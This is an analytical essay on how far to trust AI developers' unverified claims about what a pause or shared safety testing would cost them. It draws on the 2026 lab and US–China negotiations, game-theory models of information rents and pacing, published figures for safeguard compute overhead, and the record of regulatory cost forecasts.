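# When to believe an AI developer's unverified claims about what a pause or shared testing would cost it

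## The claims, the negotiations and the reason to misstate

An AI pause is an agreed halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI systems, for a set time or until the parties meet some condition. Under a shared testing regime, which is less demanding, several developers agree to run or undergo common safety tests before they train or release a model. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies spoke in favour of a slower pace and common standards, while the Chinese government and the US president both rejected a slowdown. Any agreement that follows will rest partly on what the parties tell each other about themselves, most importantly how much they would lose through restraint and the least they would accept in a deal. The other parties can seldom check either claim, and the party making it usually has a stake in whether they believe it.

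"Restraint would cost us this much" is a statement about safety cost, meaning everything a developer gives up by pausing or testing: money, computing power, time, revenue and competitive position. "We would accept no less than this" is a statement about a reservation price, the worst terms a party would still accept rather than have no agreement. The two are related, but a listener who knows the cost does not yet know the reservation price. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer 300 million dollars. If the alternative to a deal is business as usual, the developer should want about 300 million dollars' worth of something in return. If the alternative is a statute that would stop it for six months, it should sign for nothing. Both facts are private information, something one party knows about itself that the others cannot observe. (The party may not know it very precisely either,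 since much of the cost depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.)

AI developers made many public statements about cost in 2026, mostly without figures. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay also called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American companies with the most capable models are rarely more than a few months apart.

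Statements of a reservation price are rarer. The closest is in Amodei's earlier September essay, quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), where he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. By November he estimated that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Together the two remarks imply a limit of about a year on any slowdown that China does not join.

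Amodei's statements leave open what he would accept if China joined a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Amodei had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" on three grounds: authoritarian states might get there first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it possible to build AI safely. Chinese participation would remove the first ground but not the other two. So a negotiator who hears "no pause" from Anthropic cannot tell whether the company would accept a pause that included China or would refuse any pause at all.

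### Cost, promise and compliance

People who discuss these negotiations often confuse claims about cost, promises about future conduct and reports of present compliance. OpenAI's November statement contains something close to each. Altman and Brockman reported that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which would be a report of compliance if an agreement had required the pause. They added that the pause was costly. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they called this a commitment.

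A claim about conduct can be verified because conduct leaves evidence. For example, employees or outside evaluators working in the building can see whether computing clusters are running. Verification means establishing from evidence whether a statement is true or whether a party has kept an obligation. Monitoring is continuing verification, in which someone observes a party's conduct for as long as the agreement lasts. A promise can't be verified on the day it is made, so the listener has to ask whether the speaker will still want to keep it later, or whether breaking it would bring a penalty. A claim about cost is even harder to verify, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the pause, and nobody can observe the latter.

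The three also do not always go together in practice. A developer could exaggerate its cost, sign on generous terms and then comply with all of them. Another could state its cost truthfully and cheat in the second month because the cost is high. An idle cluster would show that a pause took place, but not how much revenue the developer lost by it.

### The negotiations of 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists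 of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment.

The signatories asked for less than many headlines suggested. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause, only for the ability to brake if needed. Their reason, according to the text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may do better if all hold back but each loses by holding back alone. The letter therefore also claims, though nobody presented it as a claim about cost, that slowing down alone costs a company or country much more than slowing down together with the others.

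Altman next told OpenAI employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report of 11 September relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The morning after that report, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would admit embedded outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so he was proposing a slowdown with shared testing.

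Berkowitz reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. Agreeing on the direction did not commit any of them to a duration, a threshold or a cost.

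By the middle of the month there were reports of actual talks. Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks. Business Today adds, citing The Information, that the three were planning an industry standards body. Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver so that competitors could coordinate without breaching antitrust rules, but Lehane said the companies did not need one for their safety work. President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax", but his government obtained a voluntary accord on self-policing from the companies on 29 September.

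China rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* quotes the Foreign Ministry's warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, citing NBC News, reports that the ministry also described AI development as a general trend that nobody can stop and urged countries to cooperate on the risks instead. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports to China and argued that the United States should keep its lead, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the offer was about safety alone. The refusal is still weak evidence of what terms China would accept, because China would refuse these terms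 whether it intended never to slow down or was waiting for a better offer.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that this would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism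 as unclear, and notes that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

On 30 November the companies tried again. Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating its safeguards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, notes that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two days after the new proposals, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected the American appeals,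 saying "Development is paramount". Gao is an adviser and was not announcing policy. But he described restrictions he could support, on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and these are a better guide to possible terms than anything the Foreign Ministry offered in September. Most recently, on 3 December, US officials met the signatories of the White House accord to set dates for auditors and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

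At least three negotiations are under way, with different stakes. The companies bargain with one another over standards and pace, and each wants the others to show restraint in return for its own. They also bargain with Washington over legislation, where they can offer cooperation and access, and want rules that bind their competitors too, possibly an antitrust waiver, and nothing harsher. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a harsher bill, which would ban superintelligent AI outright. A developer that takes such a bill seriously should accept worse terms than its safety cost alone would suggest. Washington and Beijing bargain over incident reports and military use, with chips as a background issue, but so far not over the pace of development.

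Some parties who would bear the costs are not part of the negotiations. The Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would be setting the limits for everyone. It also gives Amodei's list of possible international deals, from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full pause. The public discussion is mostly about the easier deals, and nobody has publicly offered to pause for a stated length of time and said what they would want in return.

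### A running example

A simple example shows why a developer might misstate its cost. A counterpart, which could be a government or a group of rival labs, wants a developer to pause for *q* months. It values the pause at 6*q* − *q*²/2, in arbitrary units, and would give concessions in return, such as access to computing power, a legal waiver or restraint of its own. The first month is worth 5.5 units to the counterpart, and each further month is worth one unit less than the one before, down to 0.5 for the sixth.

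Each month of pause costs the developer either 1 or 2 units. The two values are equally likely, and only the developer knows which is true. In models of this kind, the hidden fact is called the developer's type, so there is a low-cost type and a high-cost type. The reservation price for a pause of *q* months is *q* units for the low-cost type and 2*q* for the high-cost type.

Assume to begin with that the counterpart does know the cost, and that it makes a single offer which the developer can take or leave. It will then lengthen the pause for as long as another month is worth more to it than the month costs the developer, and it will pay just enough to cover the cost. For the low-cost developer this means stopping after the fifth month, since the sixth is worth only 0.5 and costs 1. The deal is 5 months for 5 units. For the high-cost developer the fifth month is already a bad buy, worth 1.5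 at a cost of 2, so the deal is 4 months for 8 units. (Calculus gives the same answer: the value of a little more pause is 6 − *q*, which equals the monthly cost at *q* = 5 or *q* = 4.)

Now hide the cost again, and let the counterpart believe whatever the developer tells it.

| True monthly cost | Cost the developer states | Deal | Developer's gain | Counterpart's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 months for 5 units | 0 | 12.5 |
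| 1 | 2 | 4 months for 8 units | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 months for 8 units | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 months for 5 units | −5 | 12.5 |

A low-cost developer that passes for high-cost receives 8 units for a pause that costs it 4. Making the false statement costs it nothing, so it gains 4 units. Economists call this kind of advantage an information rent, the extra payment or concession a party earns because others do not know its cost. The counterpart loses 4.5 units by believing the statement, half a unit more than the developer gains. The extra half unit is the net value of a fifth month of pause, which was worth 1.5 units and would have cost only 1, but no longer happens. Exaggeration therefore makes the pause shorter as well as more expensive, which gives people who care about the pause a reason to object even if they don't care about the concessions.

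The developer is tempted to misstate its cost only if the price it receives depends on the cost it reports. If the developer instead made the take-it-or-leave-it offer, and knew how much the counterpart valued a pause, it could ask for nearly 17.5 units for five months whatever cost it reported, so it would gain nothing by lying. In real negotiations, bargaining power lies somewhere between these extremes.

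### Reasons to understate

In the last row of the table, a high-cost developer that claims to be low-cost loses by it, getting 5 units for a pause that costs it 10. Some developers still have good reasons to make the cost of restraint sound low, and the clearest is that they want others to join. Amodei, arguing for an international speed limit on self-improving AI, wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. When he described what Anthropic had already sacrificed, he spoke of substantial chunks of its lead. Both remarks may be accurate, since the first concerns a country's position under a joint limit and the second a company's position when it acts alone, but each is also what his interests would lead him to say.

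Wanting a reputation for responsibility can also give a developer a reason to understate its costs. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and recruits and customers then push its rivals to copy them. The example works better if the practices look affordable. A developer may also want a regulator to see it as a willing partner, which is a reason not to open negotiations by claiming very high costs.

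Suppose that, in the running example, the developer receives an extra benefit *B*, from rivals who join or from a better reputation, whenever it signs the deal meant for a low-cost developer. The low-cost developer compares *B* with the 4 units it could gain by exaggerating, and the high-cost developer compares *B* with the 5 units it would lose by understating. If *B* is below 4, both types claim a cost of 2. If *B* is above 5, both claim a cost of 1. Each type does best by telling the truth only if *B* is between 4 and 5. A counterpart that does not know *B* therefore cannot tell whether to correct for exaggeration or for understatement.

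David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, suspects a further motive. Ya Libnan reports that he called Amodei's legislative plan regulatory capture and argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" while small developers cannot. If he is right, a large lab could truthfully say it can afford the rules and still profit because smaller developers cannot. Advocates of regulation answer that small models carry risks too, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. That is a fair defense of the rules, but it does not address the large labs' incentives.

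A developer that wants to look responsible sometimes has reason to give a high figure instead of a low one. Before a deal, it shows willingness by saying that restraint would cost it little, but afterwards it earns more credit by saying that the restraint hurt. The audience also matters. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, compares two accounts of the same delay to Anthropic's next model. The prospectus that the company filed on 26 October, ahead of its stock-market listing, included the delay among the risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei's essay five weeks later presented the delay as a demonstration of the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. Both accounts can be true. Anthropic presumably had reason to stress the cost when addressing investors, who could later complain of a risk they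 had not heard about, and to stress the feasibility when addressing the legislators and rivals it hoped would follow.

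## What safety costs a developer, and how industries have reported such costs

If a developer did estimate what a delay or a testing rule would cost it, the total would combine several costs, some much easier for outsiders to check than others. The easiest to check is spending on the engineers who build and run the tests, the chips the tests use and, during a pause, the chips that sit idle. Payrolls, invoices and the computing cluster's logs record this spending. The developer's managers see those records and a cloud supplier sees some of them, but other people see them only if the developer discloses them.

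Safeguards can also make the product slower or more expensive, or make the model refuse harmless requests. Any customer can time the answers and count the refusals, but can't see how the same model would perform with the safeguard switched off. The developer can find out by running the comparison.

A company's records only partly show how much revenue it lost to a delay. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $100 million a week and launches it six weeks late. Its forecasts and signed contracts may show that it expected $600 million in those weeks. The actual loss is probably smaller, because some customers wait and others keep paying for the old model, but it could be larger if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

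Estimating the value of a lost lead requires judgement. A developer has to guess how much of a gap it could later close, what being first is worth, and how far along its rivals' unreleased models are, which the rivals know better than it does.

For a company that thinks faster development could cause a disaster and ruin its own business too, reducing that risk is a benefit of slowing down. Strictly speaking, this benefit changes the company's reservation price, not its safety cost. Nobody can look up the size of the risk, and two developers with identical accounts can honestly disagree about it by a factor of ten.

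### Figures that developers have published

Most of the figures that developers have released are about computing power, and the developers produced them themselves. The best documented are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, additional models that screen conversations and block harmful material, for example on chemical or biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that they raised computing costs by 23.7% compared with the unguarded model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The company called the computing cost "moderately higher" and concluded that the system came with "only minimal additional cost".

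*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the successor system, gives nearly the same figure for the old one, 23%, but adds that the overhead and the refusals "limited the deployment viability of their system". Someone who read only the descriptions would think the overhead had gone up. In 2025 Anthropic was presenting a safeguard that it wanted people to find practical, and by January 2026 its researchers were explaining why that safeguard needed replacing.

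The successor adds about 1% to computing cost, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The first step towards it actually made the safeguard more expensive. Anthropic replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. The engineers then put a cheap filter in front, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the expensive classifier. Finally they built filters that reuse calculations the model has already made while writing its answer, which cost almost nothing to run. (The 1% applies to traffic on one model, Claude Opus 4.0. The new refusal rate, 0.05% of harmless queries, comes from a month of use on another, Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

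A developer that told a regulator in 2025 that classifiers of this kind cost about 24% extra would have been telling the truth, but within about a year that figure would have been more than twenty times too high.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because each is a share of something different. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that a new monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the computing power used to run a model rather than train it). The system inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI added that the figure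 varies a good deal between workloads.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If monitored inference is a tenth of all its computing, a 20% overhead on that inference adds 2% to the total. If it is half, the overhead adds 10%. A month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company had extended monitoring to all tool use by customers of its new flagship model "with significant compute cost", but gave no figure.

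The same August statement covers a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for models that OpenAI meant to release. It mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work, again without a figure. Readers cannot tell how much of that was engineering time, idle chips or a guess about lost progress. An outside engineer with access could check the 20% figure by running the same work with and without the monitor, but nobody could check the lost progress that way.

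### How the price of pausing depends on beliefs

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), uses a model of two firms to show how much a developer's beliefs can matter. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one, whatever the firms do.

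No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. Development costs nothing, and until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

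Start with both firms level, exactly on the safety threshold. If both race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If both pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, profit grows only at *g*(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. Future profits count for less than present ones, by a discount rate *r*. A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, because the firm collects next year's profit only if it survives until then. Per unit of current profit, the two futures are therefore worth:

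- both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- both race: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, that is, when *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that a firm gives up by pacing, so the firm compares lost growth with avoided risk. When the hazard is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. The discount rate then matters, because a more impatient firm gives less weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

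Suppose *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2. The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so this example uses years. Profits then grow at 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both pace. Pacing pays if the effective hazard is at least 0.1 a year, which is equivalent to a slightly less than 10% chance of disaster in the first year.

The table shows how this affects a stated cost. It gives the value of each future to one developer, in years of current profit, using illustrative values of 0.6 for α, 0.4 for β and 0.3 for the discount rate, and keeping the hazard constant above the threshold.

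| Hazard the developer expects | Both race | Both pace | It paces while its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 a year | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

A developer that expects the lower hazard would lose 3.3 years' worth of profit through joint pacing, while one that expects the higher hazard would gain 1.7 years' worth, even if both had the same staff, chips, customers and sales forecasts. The second developer would still lose about 1.7 years' worth of profit by pacing alone, so it could truthfully describe pacing as very costly if its rivals didn't join and as in its own interest if they did.

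Whether pacing is worthwhile depends on the developer's beliefs about both the hazard and the speed of safety research. If the developer thinks safety research moves at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The growth rates are also forecasts, though past sales give at least some evidence for them.

Applying this to negotiations requires caution for two reasons. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and the speed of safety progress, so differences in private belief would have to be added to their model. They also count only the firms' own lost profits, and a developer that cares about harm to others would accept pacing at a lower hazard than the formula implies.

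#### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

Whether firms pace depends on more than whether they prefer to. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its own. They mostly consider strategies that respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing from the threshold is not. Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

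The upper limit is the hazard above which a firm with a small lead should slow down even if its rival never does. By pacing, the leader gives up its own growth, (1 − *g*)α, but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. With the numbers above, the lower and upper limits are 0.1 and 0.3 a year. A developer that expects a hazard of 0.2 falls between them, so it would rather both firms paced, but it will race if it expects its rival to race.

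A late start makes a pause less attractive. If the firms have already passed the safety threshold, the models they have built keep creating risk during the pause, and profits stop growing until safety catches up. In the example, a developer that expects a constant hazard of 0.2 would prefer a joint pause to racing as long as safety needed no more than about 19 months to catch up. If it expected 0.12, the limit would be about five months. The length of pause the developer would accept here depends directly on the hazard it expects, and an outsider could not tell from its accounts which figure that was.

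In the last part of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new AI model becomes visible to rivals, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag. During the lag a firm can race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, the rival can't win back the lead. If the effective hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails at any lag. If it reaches the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. If it stays between the two limits, pacing survives only up to some maximum lag, which in the example is about 2.9 years at a hazard of 0.2 and six months at 0.12. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest showing outsiders internal progress early.

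Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the lost lead from the other reasons for speed. He calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. For three racing labs, the month must lower the total hazard over the period by 0.083, which he expresses as 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.75 percentage points come from impatience and from each lab counting only its own share of the danger. The rest comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

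These numbers come from assumptions rather than measurements. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to put half their computing power into research, and took the length and danger of the period from a published scenario. If that assumed research share is wrong, so is the 8.3%. The direction of the result is easier to believe, and it agrees with the lab employees' July letter. It would therefore be reasonable to ask a developer for two figures, one for slowing down alone and one for slowing down with its rivals.

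### The record of earlier forecasts

The nearest thing to a track record for such claims comes from environmental and workplace regulation, where governments forecast a rule's cost and researchers have sometimes checked the forecast afterward. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with later outcomes for 25 rules, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

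| | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

(The paper's summary mentions six underestimates of total cost, but the table of results has two. Six is the number for unit cost.)

Forecasts of total cost were too high six times as often as they were too low, partly because the rules removed less pollution than expected. The accuracy of unit cost forecasts depended on who made them. The EPA's forecasts were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four, and OSHA's record was similarly mixed. State and foreign agencies overestimated unit cost in six cases out of seven. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, forecasts of unit cost were too high in seven cases out of eight.

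Harrington and colleagues left industry's own forecasts out of this study because they suspected them of being strategic, so it did not test whether industry exaggerates, though people often cite it as evidence that industry does. They do describe one earlier comparison of forecast and actual spending on pollution equipment, made sector by sector by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett in 1980. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below actual spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger than the agency's. That fits their suspicion, but the data were too coarse to support a much stronger conclusion.

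Later work has made the conclusion less certain. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, two of whom work at the EPA, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Only a few of those studies reported total cost. They call the older finding that forecasts tend to be too high "largely suggestive", because the earlier reviews used rough measures of actual cost and often covered the same cases. One government review of 18 rules, for example, drew on Harrington and colleagues for nine of them. Their clearest finding is that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected when it forecast the costs.

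Most of these estimates cover equipment and running costs, which correspond to the developer costs that leave records. The agencies did not try to count discouraged investment or delayed innovation. A rule that binds a whole industry also does not make one firm lose its lead the way a unilateral pause would. The record is therefore more useful for judging claims about shared testing than claims about a unilateral pause.

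#### Sulphur dioxide and the ozone layer

The most quoted example is the programme Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from US power plants. Each plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted and could buy or sell allowances. The price of an allowance is a fair guide to the cost of removing one more ton, since a plant that could remove it for less would do so instead of buying. Harrington and colleagues report that early industry forecasts ran as high as 1,500 dollars a ton. That was twenty times the 1997 allowance price of 75 dollars and about ten times the price of about 150 dollars in January 1999, when they wrote.

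Much of the gap has ordinary explanations. Forecasters expected scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, to capture 80 to 85% of it, but they captured about 95%. Plants also found that they could burn a mix with 40% low-sulphur coal in older boilers, where engineers had expected a limit of 5%. Railway deregulation and other changes unrelated to the programme would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway. The 1,500 dollar figure was also the top of the range of early industry estimates, so comparing it with the market price makes the industry look worse than using a typical forecast would.

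In a similar case, the EPA's 1986 analysis generally overestimated the cost of phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That analysis influenced the American decision to sign the Montreal Protocol. One reason for the overestimate was that nobody in 1986 had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, a coolant that most new American cars have used in their air conditioners since 1991. Users of CFC-113 largely switched to other solvents and to processes that needed less solvent. A revised analysis in 1988, after firms had spent two years looking hard for alternatives, was more accurate.

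The chemical company du Pont owned patents on several promising substitutes, so it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to win customers. That would have given it a reason to make the change sound cheap. The early cost forecasts were still too high, which is hard to explain if every overestimate comes from a self-interested industry.

#### Deliberate and innocent overstatement

Regulated firms have a motive to exaggerate costs, and some surely do. But the agencies' forecasts were often too high as well, even though critics usually accuse agencies of understating costs, since an agency that wants to regulate has reason to make its rules look affordable. Something besides motive must have pushed the estimates up.

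Unforeseen innovation is the best supported explanation for unit costs that came in below forecast. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, the journal version of their study, call it an important factor, especially where rules used economic incentives. Agencies often have to show that firms can meet a rule with existing technology, so they estimate the cost of that technology without allowing for future improvements. Sometimes a simple change is enough to lower the cost. In the 1970s, officials considering a limit on a pesticide residue in cattle expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

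Incomplete compliance also makes a cost forecast look too high. Steel producers spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. Employers met the workplace lead standard largely by giving workers protective equipment rather than making the expensive plant changes the forecast had assumed, and the air in the plants stayed heavily contaminated for years. Developers could likewise spend less than forecast on a testing regime by testing less thoroughly than the negotiators had in mind. Low spending in the first year would then be weak evidence about whether the original estimate was honest.

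Agencies get much of their information from the firms they regulate, so firms' exaggerations can end up in official forecasts too. Fraas and colleagues note that firms have little reason to look for the cheapest way to comply before a rule is final. Firms will also complain when an official estimate is far too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to complain when it is far too high. Harrington and colleagues describe a study of EPA water-pollution rules from the 1970s, which found that industry sent most of the comments and that limits loosened and cost estimates rose between drafts.

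If this had badly distorted official forecasts, though, the EPA's unit cost estimates should have been too high much more often than too low, and they were not. Eleven rules are too few to settle the matter, but on this evidence innocent causes probably account for a good part of the overestimates in official forecasts. Industry's own forecasts may well also contain some deliberate exaggeration, but nobody has measured how much.

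A delay before a rule takes effect makes it even harder to infer dishonesty from a forecast that proved too high. Suppose an industry protests that a rule would be ruinous, wins a delay of several years, and then complies cheaply with a method it developed in the meantime. The cost might have been close to the industry's claim had the rule applied at once, even though critics will call the protest a false alarm. The figures for Anthropic's classifiers show how fast such a drop can happen in AI. An investigator would need to know what the firm believed when it made the forecast to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate overstatement, and the best evidence of that is the estimate the firm was using internally at the time.

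## When a bare statement can be believed

A counterpart that cannot see a developer's internal estimates has only the developer's word to go on. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty, it binds nobody, and nobody else can check it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) caution in *Cheap Talk* that such statements are not necessarily worthless. Listeners act on what they hear, so a speaker has a reason to be truthful if a misled listener would do something that also hurts the speaker.

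### Claims that both types would make

The developer in the running example has no such reason. If its cost is 1 unit a month, it gains 4 units when the counterpart believes the cost is 2, so it says "our cost is high", just as it would if the cost really were 2. The counterpart thought the two costs equally likely before hearing this, and should still think so afterwards.

It then has to choose an offer without any help from the developer. If it offers 4 months for 8 units, both types accept and it gains 8. If it offers 5 months for 5 units, only the low-cost type accepts, so it gains 12.5 half the time, or 6.25 on average. It therefore offers 4 months for 8 units, just as it would if it had believed the claim. (It can do slightly better by offering two deals at once, which a later section explains.)

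A more suspicious counterpart, one that puts the chance of a low cost above 64%, would make the 5-month offer because it is worth more to it on average. A developer whose cost really is high will refuse that offer, so no pause happens, even though a 4-month pause would have left the counterpart 8 units better off and the developer no worse off. The developer cannot prevent this by saying that its cost is high, because a low-cost developer would say the same thing.

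Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and does not want this when it is false. "Our cost is high" fails this test because a low-cost developer wants the counterpart to believe it too. "Our cost is low" fails because a low-cost developer does better by exaggerating its cost, even though the counterpart could safely believe the claim, since a high-cost developer would lose by making it. Both claims pass in the case described earlier, where the low-cost deal brings an extra benefit *B* of between 4 and 5 units, provided the counterpart knows *B*.

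Even then, the counterpart has to listen. If it ignores everything the developer says, the developer may as well talk at random, and if the developer does, the counterpart is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium implausible when the speaker has no reason to lie. In their view, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

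### Why credible claims are vague

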